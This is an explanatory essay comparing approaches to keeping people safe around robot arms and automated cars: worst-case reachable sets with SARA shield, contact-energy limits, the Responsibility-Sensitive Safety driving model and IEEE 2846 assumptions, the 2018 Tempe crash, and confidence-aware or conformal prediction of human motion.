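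These simulations show that the software does what the proof requires. They are weaker evidence about people, because every episode used the same recording with small shifts in position and timing, and the simulated person never reacted to the arm.

The sensors still have to be verified, because if they miss a hand, the shield computes the person's reachable set from the wrong position. Kim and colleagues use a neural network to infer from laser scans which parts of the workspace are occupied, and they say that full safety certification was outside the scope of their work. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) keeps the shield but replaces the worst-case human reachable set with a statistical prediction, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

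### Allowing gentle contact

Power and force limiting allows a robot to touch a person if the contact stays below certain thresholds for pain and injury. Safety doesn't require the robot to stop before every possible touch, since a slow, blunt arm can brush a person's sleeve without hurting them.

The simplest version is a speed limit for the robot. The 2024 final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 included a reduced-speed mode in which any contact counts as safe if the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots exceed contact-force limits even at that speed, and that the rule works only for blunt robots.

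A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², so at 0.25 m/s each kilogram carries about 0.03 joules (J). Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.49 J for a blunt impact on the hand and 0.11 J for one on the face. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s therefore exceeds the hand limit if its effective mass (the mass that the person feels in the collision) is more than about 16 kg, and the face limit if it is more than about 3.5 kg.

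A proof needs a condition that is sufficient by itself, and the 0.25 m/s rule is not. In practice, designers have more than this rule to guide them, because the standard also emphasises risk assessment for each application, according to the industry news site The Robot Report.

SARA shield instead limits the energy of each link according to what the link might hit. The table gives some of these limits. The last column shows the speed at which an effective mass of 4.26 kg would reach each limit. Thumm and colleagues calculated that mass for their own arm in one position.

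| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand free to move away | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand trapped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

*Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier contact mode of the shield that slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. Under the energy limits, the arm can move roughly 20 to 100 times as fast.

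For sharp tools, whether the person can move away matters a great deal, because a hand in mid-air gives way when hit but a hand on a table cannot. The shield treats a contact as free only if it can rule out trapping. It can do so if the body part cannot reach a fixed surface in time, the gap between the robot's arm and the surface stays wider than the body part, or the arm is moving away from the surface. It makes similar checks for body parts caught between two links of the arm. If two hands could be trapped together, it adds their thicknesses and applies the stricter limit.

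A trajectory now passes the check if, for every link and every body part, either the two cannot touch or the link's energy is below the limit for the kind of contact possible. The induction works as before.

### What the proof assumes

Thumm and colleagues state their assumptions openly, most of them in one section of the paper. They call three of them key.

| About | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The person | No body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s (key). |
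| | The person does not actively move into a painful contact. |
| | No body part is thicker than that of 95% of people, unless someone tells the system. |
| | Human skin withstands sharp objects about as well as the animal dew claws in the injury tests. |
| The robot and its sensors | The sensors measure the person's pose with a bounded error and delay (key). |
| | The arm follows its planned trajectory with a bounded error (key). |
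| | The designer knows the highest speed, acceleration and jerk of each joint. |
| | The links are rigid, and the arm starts from a safe state. |
| The surroundings | The model contains every fixed object against which the arm could trap someone. |

The assumption about the surroundings is easy to overlook. If somebody parks a trolley next to the bench, the arm could trap a hand against the trolley while the shield applies the higher limit for free contact. The proof also covers only the initial impact, so a separate mechanism has to stop the arm from pressing on a trapped hand afterwards.

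The method has to assume that people don't move into painful contact, which is an assumption about behaviour. The draft standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so a hand moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 J. That is more than the 0.49 J limit even if the robot arm is standing still, and no controller can stop a person from hitting a stationary object. According to Thumm and colleagues, most methods of power and force limiting make the same assumption. Even so, "only physical limits" describes the version that stops before contact better than the version that allows it.

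### How well it works

Thumm and colleagues tested how much the shield slows a robot down. They recorded six people at a table next to a stationary arm, doing five tasks for three minutes each: stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. They then replayed the 30 recordings against a simulated arm that moved between two points on the table, and measured how much of its motion the arm completed compared with an arm that ignored the people.

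| Method (with a blunt tool) | Motion completed | Provably safe under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

An older method that also limits the force of contact reached 83.4%, but its safety argument assumes that the person stands still.

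People might behave differently next to a moving arm, so Thumm and colleagues also ran the real robot while a person worked beside it. The robot completed 93.7% of the motion with the shield and 55.9% when it instead stopped at the last possible moment. These results seem to support the simulated figures.

They also tested the contact limits. For trapped body parts, the arm struck a certified force-measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 impacts exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum of varying weight 145 times and never transferred more energy than the limit allowed.

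The pendulum test is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the height of the swing shows only the energy the arm passed on as motion, which can be less than the energy the arm was carrying. In the tests with the force-measuring device, the researchers entered the position of the body part by hand, so those tests did not check whether the sensors would have found it.

Kim and colleagues, who work for the Korean robot maker Neuromeka, installed a two-armed robot on the company's production line to solder cables onto electric motors. The robot ran without a fence for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors, slowing or pausing when workers came near. The researchers then replayed recordings of ten motors to compare safety methods. Stopping whenever anything came within a fixed 20 cm margin around the table added 23% to production time. Stop zones that followed the protective-distance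 formula added 11%, and the system used on the line added 9%.

Kim and colleagues also compared their robot with SARA shield's energy limits. In the zone where the robot slows down, the faster arm carried at most 0.295 J, which is within the limits for hands, arms and torso but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below 1.2 m, but a worker who bends down to inspect a solder joint would break that assumption. Kim and colleagues calculated that lowering the speed in this zone from 70% to about 43% of normal would also satisfy the limit for the face.

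### Needless stops

A robot that prepares for the worst case will often stop for people who were never going to touch it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, found a very large cost in simulations that replayed recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds. The standard method assumed that the person was always approaching at 1.6 m/s, and it could slow the arm but not change its path. It completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, or one every six minutes, at 15% of normal pace on average. Their own controller completed 789 laps at 81% of normal pace, although it missed 7% of the points it was supposed to reach. (The laps rose nineteenfold and the average pace only about fivefold, which is hard to reconcile, but either figure is a big improvement.)

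Their controller stops less often, partly because it can move the arm aside and partly because it assumes more about how the person will move. It measures the person's speed and acceleration, assumes the acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, and predicts how close the person and the arm will get. It then tries to keep that distance above 25 cm.

Parma and colleagues also tested the controller on a real UR10e, a common industrial arm. It stayed within 1.1 cm of its planned path on average, compared with 2.3 cm for a simpler version. But at some moments the arm was still moving toward the person after the predicted distance had fallen below the minimum, because the person had moved too suddenly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger minimum distance. The worst-case formula rules out such moments for anyone who stays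 below the speed limit, so the extra laps came with a weaker guarantee.

A designer can avoid many stops without giving up the worst-case check. The proof does not depend on the controller, so the controller can choose paths on which the safety system will rarely need to intervene. Faroni and colleagues plan such paths in advance. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), Tonola, Faroni and colleagues recompute the path at least five times a second as the person moves, and report efficiency gains of up to 60% with the safety module still in place. Allowing gentle contact also helps, as the rise from 59.2% to 92.6% in the Munich experiments shows.

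Better paths cannot help when the task requires the person and the robot to come together. In the earlier example, the arm must not move toward a hand that is closer than 36 cm. If the worker waits with her hand at the hand-over point, an arm that must stop before any contact will never deliver her part. The designer then has to allow gentle contact or assume more about what she will do.

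## The second view: assume reasonable conduct

On a two-lane road, only a painted line separates a car from oncoming traffic. Suppose a designer applies the rule from the robot cell, that the car must be at a standstill before anyone could reach it, and assumes only physical limits on other drivers. Two cars approach each other at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car that reacts in half a second and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 3 seconds and 35 metres, while the oncoming car covers 60 metres. The car must therefore start braking whenever an oncoming car is within about 95 metres, in case the other driver swerves, so two cars that both follow this rule would stop before they met and never pass each other.

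Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) make a similar point in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car in the middle of a busy motorway cannot ensure that none of the surrounding cars will hit it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. They conclude that a self-driving car should, like human drivers, prepare for the worst that others might reasonably do.

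Althoff's group assumes only physical limits for people around robot arms, but he assumes more about drivers on the road. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), his reachable sets for other vehicles exclude any behaviour that would make the other driver solely responsible for an accident.

### A legal duty in mathematical form

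Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, a principle of tort law (the law of compensation for harm). People must take "reasonable care" when they do something that could hurt others, and courts decide what that means case by case. The mathematical version has to agree with how people understand the law, let the car drive nimbly enough not to block traffic, and allow engineers to prove that a car complies with it.

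RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Leave enough room when cutting in.
- Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
- Take care where you can't see.
- If you can prevent an accident without causing another, do so.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof because test driving can't provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars meet that standard, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the software that plans their driving.

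### How far behind to drive

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case RSS considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the assumption allows. The rear car takes some time to respond and may be accelerating meanwhile. Then it brakes, but only at the minimum rate the rule requires.

The rear car brakes less hard than the front car, so once it is going faster it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the very end. To prevent a collision, the initial gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's braking distance:

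d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
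| b_max | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the example, the rear car travels 10.25 m during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, which makes 65.4 m in total. The front car stops in 25 m. The minimum distance is therefore about 40.4 m, or two seconds of driving.

The rear car can measure or control the first four quantities in the table. The last, b_max, is an assumption about how hard the driver in front will brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m instead of 25, and the rear car needs about 5 m more than it has. In the worst case it hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). But a violation of the assumption need not end in a crash, because the formula also assumes that the rear car accelerates during the response time. If the rear car had held its speed instead, it would have stopped with about 40 cm to spare.

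A larger b_max makes the assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the car drive more timidly. With no limit, the last term disappears and the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because the values determine what drivers, human or robotic, may assume about one another.

### From one lane to real roads

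In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance between two cars is less than the safe distance. The rear car must then make the "proper response": after the response time, it brakes at b_min or harder, and it does not set off again while the situation remains dangerous. The safety proof is by induction, like the one for SARA shield. It shows that when the distance first becomes unsafe, the proper response still leaves enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the single-lane rule free of collisions in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

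Cars can also collide sideways, so RSS defines a safe lateral distance in the same way. A situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and lateral distances are unsafe. Two cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, but they are in danger only when one drifts toward the other. The proper response is then to stop the sideways movement.

A car in traffic has to deal with many others at once, but RSS handles them one pair at a time. Each nearby vehicle puts a limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one in front at the same time.

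Views are often blocked, which requires further assumptions. A car travelling at 30 m/s that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. If the driver had to allow for a stationary car hidden by the vehicle in front, she could never follow closer than 45 m, and people on motorways often do. RSS lets her assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead.

### Never causing an accident

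RSS guarantees that an automated car will never cause an accident, but not that it will never be in one. When an oncoming driver swerves across the line, the automated car must brake or steer away if it can do so without endangering anyone else. If it can't, the two cars collide, which doesn't violate the guarantee.

The promise is partly true by definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the party responsible for an accident as one that failed to make the proper response. A car that always makes the proper response is therefore never responsible, even if its passengers are harmed.

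The proofs also establish that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". But no proof can show that the mathematical definition of responsibility matches what a court or a bereaved family would mean by the word.

In at least one case the definition gives no clear answer. Suppose the car in front of an automated car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, which the automated car then hits. The automated car was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether anyone is responsible.

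### A standard without numbers

The engineering association IEEE (2022) has published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of a safety model must consider, but does not require RSS or any other particular model. The standard's working group defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" in IEEE's *Overview of IEEE 2846* (2022).

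The working group started from common driving situations and asked which aspects of another road user's movement could bring that person closer to the automated car. The overview gives these examples:

| Scenario | Some of the quantities to bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | Their hardest braking |
| Driving next to one | Their sideways speed and acceleration, and response time |
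| Driving between two | The follower's acceleration, gentlest braking and response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Their speed, how fast they turn, and response time |
| Someone coming the other way | Their acceleration, gentlest braking and drift within the lane |
| A junction with everyone in view | Their hardest and gentlest braking, and how fast they turn |
| A junction with hidden road users | Their acceleration forwards and sideways, and hardest braking |

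The bound in the first row is b_max from the RSS formula. As with all the other bounds, the standard gives it a symbol but no value. The working group found only two precedents in regulation. One was a German rule that allows automated vehicles to assume the vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, this rule would require the extra 5 m.

Choosing a value from data is hard. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen and took the largest observed value as the bound. In 328 cases of a car driving behind another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.0 m/s². The table shows what different values of b_max would mean for the two cars in the example.

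| Hardest braking assumed | Source of the figure | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | Largest value in Aachen | 1.5 m |
| 8 m/s² | Worked example | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | German rule | 45.4 m |
| No limit | Front car treated as stationary | 65.4 m |

(The first gap needs a separate calculation, because a front car that brakes so gently is closest to the rear car while both are still moving.)

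Nobody should follow at 1.5 m at that speed. The distance is needed for emergency stops, and the recordings contain none. Data on pedestrians also vary widely. The studies the working group reviewed reported top speeds from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about as fast as the world's best sprinters.

IEEE has since added two documents, including the amendment IEEE 2846a-2025, which covers lane changes and more types of road user. In its project plan (2023), IEEE also promised guidance on combining simple scenarios into complex ones, and said the amendment would not prescribe how an automated car should behave in them.

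The second document, IEEE 3321-2024, addresses the missing numbers. According to IEEE (2025), it describes how to find reasonably foreseeable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them by examining the results they produce in the safety model. A designer who validated the Aachen figure this way would see the resulting gap and reject the figure.

Even good values address only part of the problem. According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

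### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crossing. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph (17 m/s). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. It changed its classification of her several times, starting with a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed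 it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, to avoid false alarms and give the human operator time to take over, but the operator had been looking down toward her phone.

Uber had, in effect, made an assumption about where people cross. The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict a path across the road for somebody it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it did not assign the goal of crossing to people who were away from a crosswalk.

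Herzberg's crossing was unlawful but foreseeable. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions, and Uber's training prepared them for this. The NTSB concluded that such crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" in urban testing. Such crossings clearly had a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence", so Uber's assumption fails the test that IEEE later adopted. The standard's scenarios include pedestrians who cross against a signal, and Certad and colleagues adapted one of them to people who walk across the road where there is no crossing.

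The crash is therefore evidence against one bad assumption more than against the second view as a whole. Uber was not using RSS, which would have required the car to brake. Under its rules, a car with right of way must still let a pedestrian cross if she entered the road at a safe distance. The Volvo was travelling at about 20 m/s, and in the worked example the rear car needs 65.4 m to stop from that speed. The system detected Herzberg from 107 m, when she was already on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

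However, this calculation takes for granted that the car knows a person is there, and the Uber system did not.

The crash also shows how much the meaning of "reasonable" depends on the numbers chosen. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². A designer who assumed that the car in front would never brake harder than 8 m/s² would have been wrong about this ordinary family car.

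If Herzberg had instead stepped out 30 m in front of the car, RSS would have required the car to brake or swerve if that could help, but the car would not have been responsible under RSS for hitting her. The NTSB does not assign blame. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety practices, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Under RSS, only the parties to the collision could be responsible. That may be enough for programming a car, but someone trying to prevent another death would also want to know about the company's safety practices and the state's oversight.

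### Who decides what is reasonable

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligation and permission, describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. A gap that is normal when merging in one city may seem reckless in another. The objection is that RSS presents a social and legal judgement as a mathematical result. Measurement can test an assumed maximum speed for human hands, but it cannot settle how much risk a pedestrian should bear so that traffic can keep moving.

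Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues largely accept the premise. They write that the norms behind the duty of care are fluid and become clearer through court cases, so they want regulators to choose the parameters. They reply that every driver already relies on such judgements, and a formal model at least makes them visible. IEEE's white paper on applying the standard (2023) likewise argues that formal models make an automated car's decisions more transparent, because engineers can verify them.

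The Tempe crash supports this reply. Uber's assumption that people cross only at crossings was hidden in its software, and the public learned of it through an investigation into a death. If the company had written the assumption down, any of its operators could have objected, since their training had taught them otherwise.

Whether anyone can object in practice depends on who sees the assumptions and who can change them. IEEE sells its standard and leaves the values to developers, so outsiders can examine only the values that a company publishes. All eight voting members listed in IEEE's May 2026 status report are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies know the subject well but also gain from assumptions that let their cars drive faster and closer to others. The case for public scrutiny would be much stronger if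 regulators set the important values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, or at least required companies to disclose them.

People outside the car also need some of this information for their own safety. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reverses the question of IEEE 2846 and examines what other road users may reasonably expect of an automated car. A pedestrian who steps into the road because she expects the car to slow down is making an assumption about its designer's model.

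A fixed limit also treats all drivers alike. Under RSS with the values above, a car at 20 m/s keeps the same 40.4 m gap behind a driver who has held a steady speed for an hour as behind one who has just braked hard three times for no visible reason. Most human drivers would leave more room behind the second driver.

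## The third view: estimate behaviour and track confidence in the estimate

People are mostly predictable over the next second or two. The worker in the robot cell usually reaches for the hand-over point when a part arrives, and a driver who has just braked hard three times may well do it again. A robot that learned from such evidence could keep working in some situations where a fixed limit would stop it, and take more care in others where the limit would let it continue.

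Sometimes, though, the worker will lean across the bench for a screw that has rolled under the arm. On the third view, the robot should keep comparing its forecasts with what she does, and allow for a wider range of movements when her behaviour no longer fits the model.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced this method in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their example was a small quadcopter drone that had to cross a room where a person was walking.

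### Approximately rational people

The drone's model assumes that the person wants to reach some goal by the shortest route but does not always take the best step. Every possible step u has a value Q(u), which here is minus the total distance she would walk: the step itself plus the straight line from there to the goal. The probability that she takes the step is

P(u) = e^(β Q(u)) / Σ e^(β Q(u′))

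where the sum runs over all the steps open to her. Researchers call this the noisily rational model, or the Boltzmann model. At β = 0 every step is equally likely. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to take the best one.

Suppose the goal is 5 m straight ahead and she moves 1 m. The last two columns compare each move with walking straight to the goal.

| Direction | Q | Relative likelihood at β = 10 | At β = 0.05 |
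|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | −5.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sideways | −6.1 | 1/60,000 | 0.95 |
| Directly away | −7.0 | 1/490,000,000 | 0.90 |

β is traditionally called the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the drone's confidence in its own model, and estimate it during the flight, because a person can behave sensibly in ways the model does not account for. For example, she might walk around spilt coffee that the drone does not know about.

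### Two surprising steps

The estimate uses Bayes' rule: each value of β gains or loses credit according to how well it predicted what the person just did. Suppose that β can only be high or low, and that the drone starts with a confidence of 0.9 that it is high. The person then does something that has a probability of 0.01 under high β and 0.2 under low β. The new confidence is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.009 / 0.029 ≈ 0.31

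A second such action leaves about 0.02. The forecast also changes, because it averages the predictions under the two values of β, weighted by the drone's belief in each.

| | Confidence in the model | Forecast probability of another such action |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 3% |
| After one surprise | 0.31 | 14% |
| After two | 0.02 | 20% |

Confidence returns more slowly. If every later action has a probability of 0.5 under high β and 0.2 under low β, the drone must see seven such actions before its confidence rises above 0.9 again. The real system tracks about ten values of β. Between observations it also moves its beliefs slightly back toward equal weights, so that old evidence counts for less.

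### From a forecast to a flight path

A drone cannot follow a planned path exactly. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, an existing method that computes in advance how far the drone can stray from its plan as long as disturbances such as wind stay within a stated limit. This gives a box around each planned position that always contains the drone under those conditions. The planner adds up the forecast probabilities of all the places where the person could collide with a drone in that box, and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%. The guarantee therefore uses the worst case for the drone's deviation and a probability for the person's movement.

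Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimate is optimistic. The planner takes the riskiest single moment of a path as the risk of the whole path, but ten moments with a 1% risk each could add up to as much as 10%. They rely on constant replanning to make up for this. The model also assumes that the person does not react to the drone. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) later relaxed this assumption by having the robot also estimate how much the person and the robot influence each other.

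To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. They compared a quadcopter that updated β with two that kept it fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05.

- When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the drone that updated β kept further away from them than the other two and also arrived sooner.
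- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that updated β was several seconds faster.

They also flew a small real drone around a person. The replayed walkers could not respond to the drone, so the results provide little evidence of how people and drones would affect each other.

A less confident forecast does not always make a drone more cautious. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 assigned its model the least confidence, yet near the coffee spill it came closer to people than the drone that updated β. This may be because a very wide forecast puts little probability on any one spot. The room was 3.66 m square and the forbidden zone around the person was 30 cm square. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the probability of her being in any given area of that size would be only 0.7%. That is below the 1%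 threshold, although the allowance for the drone's own error raises the probability somewhat.

### Treating likely actions as possible ones

A designer can avoid this problem by using probabilities only to decide which actions to prepare for. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, give an example in which a robot expected a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walked straight between them to a third. With an ordinary Bayesian predictor, the robot put too little probability on the space straight ahead of her and planned a path that led to a collision. Bansal and colleagues instead discard actions below a probability threshold and treat the rest as equally possible. The reachable set under those actions included the path she took, and the robot avoided her. This method works only if the robot's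 beliefs are accurate enough that the threshold does not exclude something a person is likely to do.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, made such sets depend on confidence and updated them while an automated car was driving. Their predictor, Trajectron++, is a neural network that forecasts the mean and variance of another driver's steering and acceleration. When confidence falls, they divide the variance by β, which lies between a chosen minimum and 1. The wider forecast allows more extreme steering and acceleration, which enlarges the reachable set for the next three seconds.

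Computing a new reachable set from scratch is usually too slow for this, so Nakamura and Bansal do most of the computation in advance. They treat the limits on the other driver's steering and acceleration as additional variables in the problem, and train a neural network to solve it for a range of limits at once. On the road, the car looks up the set for the current limits, and a collision check takes 0.0037 s. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) applies the same technique to a robot near a person who walks around an obstacle.

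Nakamura and Bansal tested two unusual events from real traffic recordings, with the automated car approaching a junction at 21 m/s. In one, a stationary car made a U-turn from the far right lane. With confidence updates, the automated car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped at the line, braking at a moderate 4.2 m/s². Without them, it detected the danger 10 m before the line. It needed 22 m to stop even at its hardest braking, so it ended up in the junction and hit the other car. In the other event, a driver ran a stop sign. The predictor had expected her to stay put because the cars around her did. The automated car detected the danger 48 m before the line with confidence updates and 6 m before it without them, and again it avoided a crash only with the updates.

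These are promising results, but Nakamura and Bansal chose the minimum value of β by hand so that the car would behave well in these same two events. Their sets are also far from a worst case. At full confidence, the limits on each control cover only the central 7.5% of the forecast distribution, and at the lowest confidence they cover what was originally the central 41%. (The sets are larger than this suggests, because they include a driver who holds the most extreme permitted steering for three seconds.)

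### Whether confidence falls in time

The robot acts on a wrong forecast until its confidence falls. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) considered a bookshop robot that expects a person to walk to the door. They calculated how soon the robot could be 90% sure that its model was wrong if the person moved in the way that revealed this fastest.

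With even starting odds, the time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 s depending on where she stood, or two to six observations at the assumed rate. In the open space near the door, she can show at once that she is not going there by walking away from it, but in a cramped corner, every free direction could also be the start of a route to the door. A robot that starts with more trust in its model takes longer.

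Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot must replan faster than this and should be more careful around people in tight spaces. For an arm at a workbench, even the best case may be too slow, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.4 m in 0.9 s, more than the 1.3 m protective distance in the earlier example. More frequent observations would help, but observations a few milliseconds apart contain much of the same information.

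A robot can also allow for the delay in its plans. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated an automated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. One planner prepared for both possibilities for a third of a second and then committed to the likelier one. The cars typically collided when this planner started with the wrong belief. A second planner prepared for both until the latest time at which the other driver's intention could still be unclear. It kept an average of about half a metre between the cars even when it started with the wrong belief, and got further than a planner that prepared for both throughout.

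However, the latest time exists only because Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the other driver would never take an action with a probability below 0.27 given her real intention. Without this assumption, she could keep the robot uncertain about her intention indefinitely.

### A person who misleads the robot

Bajcsy and colleagues also computed how a person could hide which of two places in a living room she was walking to. The best strategy was to zigzag. Someone looking for dropped keys might do the same without meaning to deceive anyone. Confidence tracking has trouble with this kind of walking, because each step fits the model reasonably well and so gives the robot little reason to doubt it.

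In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to make a robot safe even against deliberate deception. They still need an assumption, the inference hypothesis, that a person will not take any action that makes sense only for a type of person the robot has almost ruled out. For example, if the robot is nearly certain that somebody is on foot, it assumes that person will not suddenly move at the speed of a vehicle. Within this limit, the robot prepares for the most harmful behaviour possible, including behaviour designed to keep it uncertain.

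The analysis covers the robot's beliefs as well as everyone's positions, so the robot can also plan actions to gain information. In one simulation, a car approached a person who was crossing the road either on foot or on a Segway, a fast self-balancing scooter. The person alternated between movements typical of walking and of riding. The car steered to one side, which provoked a movement that showed the person was on foot. A pedestrian could not get back across quickly enough to be in danger, so the car then passed safely on the other side.

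Hu and colleagues first tested a version simple enough to solve almost exactly, with 1,000 simulated encounters for each driving policy. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

| Policy | Failures when the hypothesis holds | Failures when the person mildly violates it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Hu and colleagues' policy | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7–4.8 s |
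| Always prepare for both types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

Their policy was almost as fast as the most trusting one and only slightly less safe when the person broke the assumption. A larger version, with nine possible destinations, was too complex to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution by machine learning, which they say removes the theoretical guarantee. In this version, the policy failed in 5.7% of encounters with a hostile person who respected the hypothesis and in 36.4% with one who did not. The violation was more severe than in the simple version because the person could ignore the hypothesis completely.

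Few pedestrians deliberately try to get hit. The policy failed in 0.5% of encounters with a simulated person who was walking to a destination slightly imprecisely. The hostile cases matter mainly because they show how much the safety of the larger system depends on the inference hypothesis.

### Conformal prediction

All these methods need the model's probabilities to be at least roughly sensible. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, does not, because it measures how wrong the model's past predictions were and adds a matching margin to new predictions.

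Suppose an engineer records 99 reaches by workers, measures how far the hand ended up from where a model predicted each time, and sorts the errors by size. If nothing distinguishes the next reach from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. If that error was 12 cm, a sphere with a radius of 12 cm around the predicted position has at least a 90% chance of containing the hand.

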